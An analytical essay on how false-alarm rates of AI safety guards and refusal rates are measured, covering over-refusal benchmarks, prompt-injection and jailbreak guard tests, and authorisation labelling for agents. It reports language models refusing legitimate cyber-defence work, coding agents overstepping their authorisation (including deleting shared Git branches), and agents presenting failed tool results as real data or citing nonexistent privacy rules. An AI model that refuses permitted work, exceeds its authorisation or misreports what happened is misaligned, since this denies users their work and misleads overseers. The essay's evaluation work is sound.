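A guard with a very low false-alarm rate on AgentHarm's harmless tasks has passed an easy test, even though those tasks are paired with harmful ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote them to measure how well an agent could do such work when it didn't refuse. They therefore designed the tasks to keep refusals low, and the models they tested almost never refused them. In the passport example, the words "dark web" and "fake" are enough to tell the two tasks apart. A harder pair would use the same wording and differ only in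 authorisation, as in the earlier example of the forty database records.

**Prompts that models refused.** OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, has a large part and a small part. For the large part, a lightly restricted model wrote 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories and turned each request into five prompts that should be safe but might trigger a refusal. Cui and colleagues kept the 80,000 prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe, whether or not any model refused them. For the small part, called Hard-1K, they randomly drew about 1,000 prompts from the safe ones that at least three large models had refused.

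This filter raises the refusal rate because it keeps only prompts that several models refused. Cui and colleagues name six models as examples of those used in the filter. If these six are the whole list, each prompt in Hard-1K was refused by at least three of them, so their average refusal rate on the set must be at least 50%, however rarely they refuse in ordinary use. Their published rates on Hard-1K average 62%. Five of the six also have a published rate on the full set, and those five average 6% on the full set and 57% on Hard-1K.

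The filter also penalises some models more than others.

| Model | Named as a filter model | Refusals on the full set | Refusals on Hard-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, early version (0301) | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, later version (0125) | Yes | 0.9% | 12.7% |
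| Mistral Large | No | 1.4% | 9.7% |

The early GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost four times as often as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but Claude 3 Opus refused far more often on Hard-1K. Cui and colleagues detected refusals by keywords on the full set and with GPT-4 on Hard-1K. The change in method can't explain the reversal, because the two methods differed by half a percentage point or less for both models on a sample.

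The Llama 2 models give the clearest comparison because they belong to one family. Of the three, the 70B model refused least often on the full set and most often on Hard-1K, and it is the only one that Cui and colleagues name as a filter. The researchers themselves suggest that how they built the subset may be the cause. Being a filter doesn't guarantee a high refusal rate, though. The later GPT-3.5 Turbo refused so rarely that it can have added few prompts to Hard-1K, and its rate there stayed low. The other two Llama 2 models refused often on Hard-1K without being filters, probably because related models refuse similar prompts. Cui and colleagues call the Hard-1K results amplified and recommend the full set as a guide to normal use.

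A team that builds a benign set from users' complaints about its own guard creates the most extreme form of the same bias. The guard blocked every case in the set, so its false-alarm rate there is 100%. Any other guard will look better on that set, even one that blocks twice as many harmless actions in real use.

These sets no longer challenge leading models. By 2024, according to Cui and colleagues, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. But researchers still build on them. Islam and colleagues use XSTest in 2026 to check their guard for over-refusal, and report a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* takes 101 of its matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests from AgentHarm. When new papers use these sets, readers should expect very different levels of difficulty, because XSTest's safe questions were designed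 to provoke refusals and AgentHarm's harmless requests were designed to avoid them.

Some papers report the share of harmless work completed instead of a false-alarm rate. *SafeHarbor* (2026) presents a safety framework that gives an agent a memory of harmful patterns and their safe exceptions. It reports a "benign utility" of up to 63.6% with GPT-4o on ambiguous harmless tasks, and a refusal rate above 93% on harmful requests. Readers can't work out a false-alarm rate from this benign utility figure, just as they can't from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's usability rate. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, GPT-4o scored 89.9% even when Andriushchenko and colleagues left refusals out, so some of the shortfall in *SafeHarbor*'s figure probably has causes other than blocking.

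### Attacks from one source, harmless cases from another

A benign set can also mislead when it differs from the attacks in a way unrelated to danger. Mozilla.ai tested ten guards against prompt injection in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. The attacks came from BIPIA, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails and tables. It has no harmless cases, so the testers added 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix.

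As a result, every email in the test contained an attack, and the harmless cases came from a collection of prompts written for chat models. A guard that flagged anything resembling an email could have caught every attack with almost no false alarms. In real use, it would have blocked all its users' ordinary mail. The test can't distinguish this guard from one that recognises malicious instructions. To do so, it would also need the same emails without the planted instructions.

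Usher-Smith and colleagues describe the medical version of this design, in which researchers recruit sick people from a hospital and healthy people from the community. In their simulations with 20% of people ill, the false-alarm rate was 1% in a population with few borderline cases, as such a study might produce, and 5% in a population with an ordinary spread. They also imagine a doctor reading two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The false-alarm rate is 3% in the first report, which compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and 8% in the second, which covers the general population.

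It is not known whether any of Mozilla.ai's ten guards relied on such a shortcut, but the results suggest that several did not separate the sources cleanly. The false-alarm rates can be calculated from the precision and the share of attacks caught, which the post reports. PIGuard, the guard it recommends, caught 96% of the 11,250 email attacks with a precision of 0.79. It therefore raised about 10,800 correct alarms and 2,870 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 26% on the harmless prompts. Another guard, Deepset, caught nearly every attack but flagged about 56% of the harmless prompts.

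The post nevertheless describes PIGuard as "permissive enough to allow benign prompts through". That is easier to believe from its precision, particularly the 0.88 it reached in the second test. Precision rose because the second test had twice as many attacks. The harmless prompts were the same, and the false-alarm rate was again about 26%. That rate applies only to chat prompts. Someone with an email agent needs the rate on harmless emails, and the test included none.

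### The mix of tasks

Even when two organisations use the same guard and face equally difficult cases of each kind, their rates will differ if they do different work. The overall rate is a weighted average:

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where each w is one kind of task's share of the harmless cases and each f is the false-alarm rate for that kind.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) shows how much rates can differ between kinds of work. Campbell's team at Scale, an AI company, analysed 2,390 interactions with language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so all were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. These were refusals by the models themselves, not blocks by a separate guard, but the mix of cases affects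 the overall rate in the same way for both.

| Kind of task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weaknesses) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

If 80% of a team's requests were log analysis and 20% were system hardening, the models would refuse 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 43.8% = 8.8% of them at these rates. For a team with the shares reversed, they would refuse 35.0%. Neither figure matches the competition's 12.2%, and the 26-point gap between the teams comes entirely from their mix of requests, since the models are the same.

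Campbell attributes much of the variation to vocabulary. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", which defenders need as much as attackers do. Log analysis involves little of this language. Stating that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals and may have increased them. When the team removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That comparison is hard to interpret because prompts chosen for having been refused should start at 100%, and the post doesn't explain the 21.8%. The post also doesn't give the number of requests for each kind of task, so the 0% for log analysis could be based on a dozen requests or a thousand.

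Differences in mix can make a guard look worse overall even if it has a lower false-alarm rate on every kind of task. Suppose guard C blocks 10% of harmless hardening actions and 0.5% of harmless log reading, while guard D blocks 15% and 1%. If C's developer tests on a set that is 80% hardening and D's developer on one that is 20% hardening, with log reading making up the rest of each, C's published rate is 8.1% and D's is 3.8%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of task avoids the problem, because readers can then weight the rates by the mix of tasks in their own work.

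Reweighting this way assumes that hardening actions in the test are about as difficult as those in the reader's own traffic, but "hardening" may cover anything from changing a password rule to disabling a firewall. It also requires enough cases of each kind. XSTest has 25 questions per type, so even if a model refuses none of them, its true refusal rate for that type could be as high as 13% by the Wilson formula.

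### Whether a hard set gives an upper bound

A guard's false-alarm rate on a hard benign set is a ceiling on its rate in real use if its rate on every kind of harmless case in real use is no higher than the hard-set rate. The overall rate in real use is a weighted average of the rates on each kind, so under that condition no mix of cases can exceed the hard-set rate. A developer who argues that real use is easier, whether to defend a poor result on the hard set or to promise customers an even lower rate after a good one, is relying on this condition.

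The condition is likely to hold when the hard cases are selected from the same pool as the ordinary ones because they tend to cause false alarms. OR-Bench selected Hard-1K from its full set this way, and all 20 models with published rates for both refused more on Hard-1K. But a valid upper bound can still be too high to be useful for planning. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of Hard-1K and only 9.0% of the full set.

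The condition fails when real use contains a kind of case that the hard set leaves out. Islam and colleagues' guard, in the version trained on WildGuardMix, had a false-alarm rate of 4.0% on XSTest, which was designed to provoke false alarms. The rate was higher on all four other sets, at 5.3% on ToxicChat, 6.1% on WildGuardMix, 9.1% on WildJailbreak (a collection for testing resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and 40.1% on AEGIS2.0. Different rules for what counts as safe probably explain part of the 40.1%, but a customer's rules may also differ from XSTest's. If only a tenth of a customer's harmless prompts resembled those in AEGIS2.0, they alone would add 4 percentage points to the customer's false-alarm rate, enough to reach the supposed ceiling.

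XSTest is hard because its safe questions contain alarming words. A guard that handles such words correctly can still raise false alarms on other harmless cases. In an extreme example, the classifier in *Parallax* mistook ordinary file writes for prompt injections. Questions about killing Python processes would not have revealed that flaw, and a test set built on other guesses about what makes a case difficult would probably have missed it too. Difficulty depends on both the guard and the case, so a set that is hard for one guard may be easy for another.

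Sampling error weakens the bound further. A rate of 4.0% on XSTest's 250 safe questions is 10 false alarms, with a Wilson interval of 2.2% to 7.2%. Even if XSTest were harder than everything in a customer's traffic, the ceiling to plan for would be about 7%. To get a more dependable ceiling, a customer could sort its own harmless actions by kind, test the guard on enough cases of each, and use the upper end of the interval for the worst kind.

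## Who decides that a blocked action was harmless

To count false alarms, someone first has to decide which blocked actions were harmless. The text of the request is often enough to decide this for a chatbot, but for an agent the answer often depends on authorisation, meaning what the user or the organisation has permitted. The earlier example of the forty database records is one such case.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built on this principle. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, with the same amount and recipient, in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. Only the evidence of permission changes, so a guard that always blocks and a guard that never blocks are each wrong half the time. On the 160 cases used for the final test, a guard designed to detect harmful content allowed all 80 lawful operations (a false-alarm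 rate of 0%) and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones (a miss rate of 90%).

Clues that seem related to permission can also mislead a guard. In all 24 matched cases in *Influence Is Not Authority*, an authorised action looked more like an attack when one of its values came from a legitimate tool result instead of the user's request.

### One deletion under two readings of consent

In Git, the version-control system most programmers use, a branch is a separate line of work. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server the team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic writes that its guard would block this command because the request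 was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The block is correct if consent covers only what the user clearly specified, because the user never mentioned the server and so didn't authorise the deletion. A broader reading of consent includes whatever a sensible colleague would do to carry out the request. On that reading, the block is a false alarm if the team normally deletes its old shared branches, because the user probably meant those as well.

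*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of intent that help describe this disagreement. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it, inferred intent is the software's interpretation of that request, and authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that existing permissions and risk rules allow. The two readings of the branch request differ in inferred intent. A rule against deleting shared branches would make the deletion unauthorised under either reading.

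Suppose a test contains 990 actions that everyone agrees are harmless and 10 deletions like this one. The guard blocks 2 of the 990 and 8 of the deletions. On the narrow reading, the false-alarm rate is 2 ÷ 990, or 0.2%, and the guard catches 80% of harmful actions. On the broad reading, the false-alarm rate is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1.0%, and the test contains no harmful actions.

Anthropic instructs its guard to read consent narrowly, so anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat the strictness of this reading as an adjustable setting. A guard that requires explicit, specific confirmation lets fewer unauthorised actions through but also rejects more genuine authorisations. Labelling the test actions also requires a rule for what counts as consent, and the developer should fix that rule before the test. If the developer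 tightens the guard and the labelling rule together, the measured false-alarm rate may hardly change even though users find more of their work blocked.

### Rules written by benchmark authors

Deleting stale branches is also one of the 69 kinds of DevOps task (building, releasing and running software) in the benchmark from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested agents with no guard and no human approval, but the benchmark's labels could also be used to test a guard.

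Each task has two lists written by hand. The intended set contains the objects that the agent should change, and the over-scope set contains everything it must leave alone. A program compares the system before and after the run. It records a wrong target if the agent changes the wrong object, and an overreach if the agent uses a broader or more destructive command than the task needs, even when the command reaches the right object.

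Ji and colleagues then varied only the instruction, using four levels of clarity about the action, four of precision about the target and two of potential damage. This produced 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in total. The three dimensions follow a US government standard for access control, under which permission depends on the action, the object and the environment, as well as who is asking.

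The agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of model and agent software. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. Vague targets reduced correctness the most. Of the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction identified the target uniquely, compared with only 8.6% when the instruction was vaguest.

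The correct target stays the same in all 32 versions, which is a problem for anyone using these labels to test a guard. Suppose the instruction mentions "the old one" and three branches fit. If the agent happens to pick the intended branch, its action is labeled harmless. A guard that stops the agent to ask which branch the user meant is then scored as raising a false alarm, even though asking was sensible. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may fail to credit a defensible alternative, and that people could dispute the minimal scope of a few tasks. Because a program applies these rules the same way every time, repeating the test will never reveal a questionable rule.

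Authors can remove the ambiguity by stating the permission in the prompt, but then the agent no longer has to infer what the user would permit, which is where real agents go wrong. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an out-of-scope action as one that the prompt does not authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads a location listed in advance as sensitive. They ran Claude Code on pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage setting out the scope of consent. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and 0.0% with it.

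Qu and colleagues also had 50 samples labelled again. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73, and the rules had flagged every overstep found in the second labelling. If both results compare the rules with the same new labels, every disagreement was a run that the rules flagged and the annotator did not. Rules that are too strict would produce this pattern.

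A list of rules can also be incomplete. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 286 tasks an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the completion criteria and a list of actions outside the assignment. The lists derive from 44 documented incidents. An agent can overstep in a way that isn't on the list, and the run will still count as authorised. A developer who used the authorised runs as a benign set would therefore include some harmful actions.

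The contracts also show that the number of false alarms depends on whether labels track permission or damage. Agents acted without authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and 36.6% of those oversteps came from tasks in which the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Blocking one of these actions would count as a false alarm if the developer labels by damage, but as a correct block if the developer labels by permission. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses another standard, derived from professional norms and workplace policies, under which a user's wish is not always enough to authorise an action.

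### People, models and everyday use as sources of labels

Human annotators can weigh circumstances that a fixed rule leaves out, but they don't always agree. Jing and colleagues asked three people with security experience to label all 200 contexts independently. The three were unanimous on 186, with a kappa of 0.91, and after discussing the other 14 they overturned three majority verdicts. They labeled two contexts lawful that are unclear under a stricter reading of who may issue an approval. The annotators may also share a professional bias. Jing and colleagues caution that people in medicine, law or finance might interpret some of the policies differently.

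In another part of the test, two access-control systems computed the correct answers for 1,594 requests from their formal policies. One guard that had made no mistakes on the 160 written cases wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests in this part's test set, or 22.7%. The policies leave no room for interpretation, so those denials are the guard's own errors. However, few instructions to an agent come with a formal policy.

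A language model can label far more cases than people can. Zhang and colleagues used one to detect unauthorised actions, and a human who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's labels agreed with it on 97. Disagreement on 3% of runs matters little when the rate being measured is 19.2%, but it would matter a great deal in a benign set meant to establish a rate of 0.4%.

It is unclear whether model judges tend to label too many actions harmless or too few. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its guard had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. A judge with that weakness would label unauthorised actions as harmless. But *DelegationBench* (2026) cites work in which models wrongly held back authorised actions far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe ones. Such a judge would remove harmless cases from the benign set, probably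 the ones that are hardest for guards. If the judge and the guard are similar models, they may also make the same mistakes. The judge would then label many of the guard's mistaken blocks as correct, and the measured false-alarm rate would be too low.

A model judge must also be asked the right question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes using a model to grade flagged sessions, partly on a scale of harm severity. A fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace scores 0 on that scale, whether or not the user permitted it.

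Users' approvals are attractive as labels because users know best what they meant, but users also approve actions without reading them. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. If approved actions are labeled benign, some harmful ones will be included. Rejections are unreliable too, since a user may reject a harmless action after changing their mind.

The easiest method is to assume that all ordinary traffic is harmless. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate on 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents but does not explain how it determined that the calls were harmless. Some of its employees' agents have done harm. The company keeps a log of such incidents, and in one of them an agent deleted branches from a server after misunderstanding an instruction. Harmful actions may be very rare in this traffic, but if the classifier blocks few harmless actions, even a small number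 of harmful ones can distort its measured false-positive rate.

### What a few wrong labels do to a low rate

Let e be the share of the benign set that is really harmful, f the guard's true false-alarm rate and c its catch rate, the share of harmful actions it blocks. A benign set with hidden harmful cases is mixed traffic, so the measured rate m follows the same formula as the denial rate:

m = (1 − e)f + ec

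Suppose a benign set of 10,000 actions has e = 0.3%, so it contains 30 harmful actions and 9,970 harmless ones. A guard with a catch rate of 83% and a true false-alarm rate of 0.15% blocks about 25 of the harmful actions and 15 of the harmless ones. The developer counts all 40 blocks as false alarms and reports a rate of 0.4%, more than two and a half times the true rate, even though most of the blocks were correct.

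With the same 0.3% of wrong labels and the same catch rate, the effect shrinks quickly as the true rate rises.

| True false-alarm rate | Measured rate | Share of counted false alarms that were correct catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.40% | 62% |
| 1% | 1.25% | 20% |
| 5% | 5.23% | 5% |
| 20% | 20.19% | 1% |

Label error can thus account for most of a false-alarm rate below 1% but has little effect on a rate of 20%. It can also reverse the ranking of two guards. On this benign set, a perfect guard would block all 30 mislabeled harmful actions and have a measured false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while a guard that never blocked anything would have a rate of 0%.

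It takes far more wrong labels to shift a high false-alarm rate than a low one. To make a true rate of 15% look like 20% at the same catch rate, more than 7% of the examples labelled benign would have to be harmful. That is very unlikely in everyday traffic, but less so in a set built from requests with disputed authorisation. Even the three experts in *Same Operation, Different Permission* disagreed on 7% of their contexts.

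The opposite error, labelling harmless actions as harmful, lowers the measured rate. Suppose that all 10,000 actions are harmless, that 100 of them look dangerous, and that the guard blocks 30 of those 100 and 10 of the other 9,900. The true false-alarm rate is 0.4%. If a cautious labeller marks the 100 suspicious actions as harmful, 30 false alarms are counted as correct blocks and the measured rate falls to about 0.1%.

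When the rate is low, a developer can correct most of the first kind of error by having people review every block, since 10,000 actions produced only 40 blocks. The reviewers should also see some allowed actions, without being told which actions were blocked, so that the guard's verdict doesn't influence theirs.

### Technical failures that look like safety decisions

Counts of false alarms or refusals include some events that were not judgements about safety. Jing and colleagues had a small language model review operations and return its verdict in a structured format. In three runs, it gave no usable verdict on 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, and each such failure blocked the operation. Only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful operations went through. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 68 or 69 went through. Counting blocked lawful operations as false alarms would give a rate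 of about 85% before the repair and 15% after it, a difference due mostly to formatting.

An agent's own explanation can also hide a failure. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, studied what agents tell users when a tool fails silently, meaning it reports success but returns nothing useful. She gave four models 12 simulated business tools and 30 routine requests, such as looking up an account balance or a patient's allergies. She ran each request with four kinds of failure: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code and a record with its contents missing. There was no guard, and neither the tools' descriptions nor the standing instructions mentioned privacy or permission.

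Singh excluded 84 of the 480 runs because they ended in errors such as endless retries. Another model sorted the remaining 396 answers. The agent presented the empty result as real information in 56.6% of them, for example by stating that no transactions existed, and admitted a technical problem in 43.2%. It gave a false safety or permission reason in one run (0.25%).

Singh then repeated the experiment with added instructions to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information. False safety reasons appeared in 15 of 380 valid runs, or 3.95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 6.4%. One agent answered a request for a patient's allergies by citing "privacy and security protocols" that didn't exist. A human checked all 16 cases from the two conditions without seeing the model's labels and confirmed 15 of them.

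The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the interval understates the uncertainty about its size. Nine of the 15 cases involved the medical-records tool, which had only two requests, so the runs were far from independent. The experiment also had no condition with working tools. Under the privacy instructions, some agents might have withheld a medical record even if the tool had returned one, which would be ordinary over-refusal. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

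Singh distinguishes these answers from over-refusal because the broken tool, not the user's request, triggers them. A count based on the wording of the agents' replies would record them as 15 refusals of harmless requests. The number they add to a real count depends on how often tools fail. If tools fail silently in 5% of runs and agents give a false safety reason in 3.95% of those, about 0.2% of all runs will look like refusals. That would be half of a reported over-refusal rate of 0.4%, but a hundredth of a rate of 20%.

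A guard's log would contain none of these cases, because the guard blocked nothing. For refusals by the agent itself, Singh suggests comparing each reply with what the tool returned and flagging replies that cite a policy after an empty result. In the runs without privacy instructions, a simple keyword version of this check raised no false alarms, but it missed the one real case, in which the agent blamed the limits of its functions instead of citing a policy.

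## How strictness, position and version change the rate

A guard's false-alarm rate can change several-fold, on the same cases with the same labels, if its developer makes it stricter, has it check a different part of the agent's work, shows it more information or replaces the model inside it. The miss rate usually changes too.

### The curve behind a single rate

In the earlier model, guard A gives routine harmless cases a mean score of 0. Suppose it gives harmful cases a mean score of 3, with the same spread. At a threshold t, its catch rate r is then:

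r = 1 − Φ(t − 3)

Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.65 | 0.4% | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1.28 | 10.0% | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.84 | 20.0% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Below every score | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Each point on it is an operating point, a strictness setting with its own catch rate and false-alarm rate. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the guard blocks nothing and both rates are 0%, and ends at the top right, where it blocks everything and both are 100%. A guard that blocked at random would block harmful and harmless cases at the same rate, so its curve would be a straight diagonal. The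 better the guard, the more its curve bows towards the top left.

Guard A can therefore have a false-alarm rate of either 0.4% or 20% on the same cases. Someone who saw only those two numbers might prefer the 0.4% version without knowing that it misses more than a third of harmful actions. The false-alarm rates of two guards can be compared fairly only when their miss rates are equal.

How much the false-alarm rate rises for a given gain in the catch rate also depends on the starting threshold. Lowering the threshold from 2.65 to 2.00 raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 1.9. Lowering it from 1.28 to 0.84 raises the catch rate by less than 3 points and the false-alarm rate by 10.

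Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0.983 for guard A here. The area doesn't depend on a threshold, which is convenient but also a weakness, because a guard in use always has one.

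### A large area and a catch rate of zero

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guard that checks an agent's tool calls and their results against what the user asked for. A language model rates its confidence, from 0 to 1, that each call or result is out of line with the request. The guard raises an alarm if that confidence reaches a threshold set by the developer, which is 0.7 in the example configuration. The developer also chooses the model, and OpenAI compares six.

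| Model inside the guard | Area under the curve | Catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 4.0 seconds |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.9998 | 99.8% | 5.9 seconds |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.9987 | 99.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9990 | 99.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 98.6% | 1.5 seconds |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0.0% | 1.2 seconds |

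The page is undated, but it was online by 17 November 2025 and includes GPT-5, which came out that August. The table therefore doesn't cover any model from 2026.

GPT-4.1-nano ranks a harmful trace above a harmless one about 94% of the time, which means the area under its ROC curve is about 0.94. Yet it catches no harmful traces at a 1% false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates between 0% and 1% take up only a hundredth of the graph's width, so catching nothing there lowers the area by at most 0.01. The rest of the area comes from settings with more false alarms, including many that no developer would accept.

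Other figures for the same model show how abruptly its curve rises. OpenAI reports precision at several catch rates, which can be converted into false-alarm rates because the test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless traces. At a catch rate of 80%, the precision is 0.982, so the 400 correct alarms come with about 7 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At a catch rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate is about 16%, and at 95% it is about 42%. Allowing about seven false alarms instead of the five allowed at a 1% rate therefore takes the model from catching nothing to catching 80%.

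OpenAI doesn't explain the jump, but tied scores are the likely cause. A small model asked for a confidence score may use only a few round values. If seven harmless traces share the top value with hundreds of harmful ones, any threshold blocks either all of them or none, and only blocking none keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

On this test, GPT-4.1-nano would be a usable guard for a developer who could accept a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but useless for one who needed 1% or less. The area under its ROC curve, 0.943, doesn't show this difference. Even where the model is usable, it saves only a third of a second per check over the default.

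The other five models' results look nearly perfect, but the test was probably easy. OpenAI generated the 1,000 traces synthetically. In its example of a harmful trace, the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting, and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. An unrelated call like that is much easier to recognise than a deletion that goes slightly beyond the user's request. The sample is also small for rates this low. A 1% false-alarm rate on 500 harmless traces is five false alarms, with a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.3%.

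The table also doesn't give either error rate at 0.7, the threshold in the example configuration, which a developer would start with. It gives each model's catch rate at whatever threshold produced a 1% false-alarm rate on these traces, but doesn't give those thresholds. Someone who copies the example configuration therefore doesn't know what trade-off they have chosen between false alarms and missed cases. A threshold of 0.7 may also be stricter for one model than for another, since one may score a trace 0.9 and the other may score the same trace 0.6.

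### When "controversial" counts as an alarm

Some guards return labels instead of scores. For these, choosing whether a middle label counts as safe or unsafe works like setting a threshold. In January 2026, Mou and colleagues published TS-Bench, a benchmark that labels each recorded agent step as safe, controversial (potentially unsafe) or unsafe. Their own guard, TS-Guard, uses the same three labels. They scored every guard twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

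The rule applies to both the guards' verdicts and the correct labels, so switching modes usually changes how both are treated. The exception is the 1,220 steps from the earlier calculation, which come from a prompt-injection test called AgentDojo. None of these steps is labelled controversial, so only the treatment of the verdicts changes. The same calculation gives the false-alarm rates below.

| Guard | Strict: false-alarm rate | Strict: catch rate | Loose: false-alarm rate | Loose: catch rate |
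|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 7.4% | 89% | 0.8% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 100% | 21% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 92% | 14% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 99% | 13% | 46% |
| ShieldAgent | 54% | 97% | 54% | 97% |

TS-Guard wrongly flags 64 safe steps in strict mode and 7 in loose mode, which treats its middle verdict as a pass. A developer could truthfully advertise loose mode's false-alarm rate of 0.8%, but the guard would then miss nearly half of the unsafe steps, because loose mode also drops 129 correct alarms.

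For GPT-4o, by contrast, loose mode removes 359 of 540 false alarms and loses only 3 of 352 catches. Whether a middle verdict should block an action therefore depends on the guard, and a developer can find out only by counting how many safe and unsafe actions get that verdict. The developer could also send those actions to a slower second check, as two-stage guards do.

Some guards rank differently in the two modes. Qwen2.5-7B has a higher false-alarm rate than GPT-4o in strict mode and a lower one in loose mode, although it then misses more than half of the unsafe steps. ShieldAgent gives only two verdicts, so its rates are the same in both modes. If one paper reported strict results and another loose ones, a reader could easily mistake the change of mode for a difference between guards.

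Some classifiers can be compared even when they run in different modes. TS-Guard in strict mode raises fewer false alarms than Qwen3-8B in loose mode and also catches more unsafe steps, so it is better on this test whichever error matters more. TS-Guard in strict mode and GPT-4o in loose mode can't be ranked this way, because TS-Guard raises a third as many false alarms but misses 37 unsafe steps, while GPT-4o misses 3.

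A more lenient reading can even raise the false-alarm rate when the correct labels include controversial ones. Another part of TS-Bench, drawn from Agent Security Bench, has 2,700 safe, 1,466 controversial and 1,071 unsafe steps. TS-Guard's false-alarm rate there rises from 4.0% in strict mode to 6.2% in loose mode. The guard raises fewer alarms in loose mode, but the controversial steps then count as harmless, so any that it rates unsafe become false alarms. These make up at least 150 of its 257 false alarms in loose mode, because it flagged only 107 of the safe steps even in strict mode.

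ShieldAgent's verdicts are the same in both modes, so its results show the effect of the labels alone. It raised 2,334 alarms on these steps. Relabelling the controversial steps raises its catch rate from 52% to 77% and lowers its false-alarm rate from 37% to 36%.

TS-Guard's low false-alarm rates don't carry over from one dataset to another in either mode. In strict mode, it flagged 95 of 206 safe steps (46%) from AgentHarm, compared with 7.4% of those from AgentDojo. ShieldAgent flagged 91% of the same 206 AgentHarm steps.

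### Where the guard looks and what it is shown

A guard's position determines what it has to judge. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, a study from October, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and its tasks fixed while changing the guard's position and input. An embodied agent is a model that controls a body, such as a household robot. In this study, the body was in a simulator with more than 80 floor plans and 17 possible skills. A planning model turns an instruction into a list of low-level actions, which the agent then carries out.

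The researchers measured false alarms on 300 safe household tasks and misses on 300 unsafe instructions, such as ones that would start a fire. They disguised the unsafe instructions with five jailbreak methods. Three use templates, one adds an optimised string of characters, and one has another model keep rewriting the request until it works. Guards could check the instruction before planning (which the study calls the perception stage), the finished plan, or each action just before the agent performed it. Some also received an image of what the agent saw.

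These results use DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. The miss rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard never intervened, averaged over the five attacks.

| Guard | What it checks | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Instruction, text only | 2.68% | 40.3% |
| Llama Guard | Instruction and image | 1.67% | 55.4% |
| Llama Guard | Plan, text only | 18.39% | 48.3% |
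| EMBGuard | Instruction, text only | 18.06% | 32.1% |
| EMBGuard | Plan, text only | 26.76% | 40.3% |
| EMBGuard | Plan and image | 18.12% | 69.4% |
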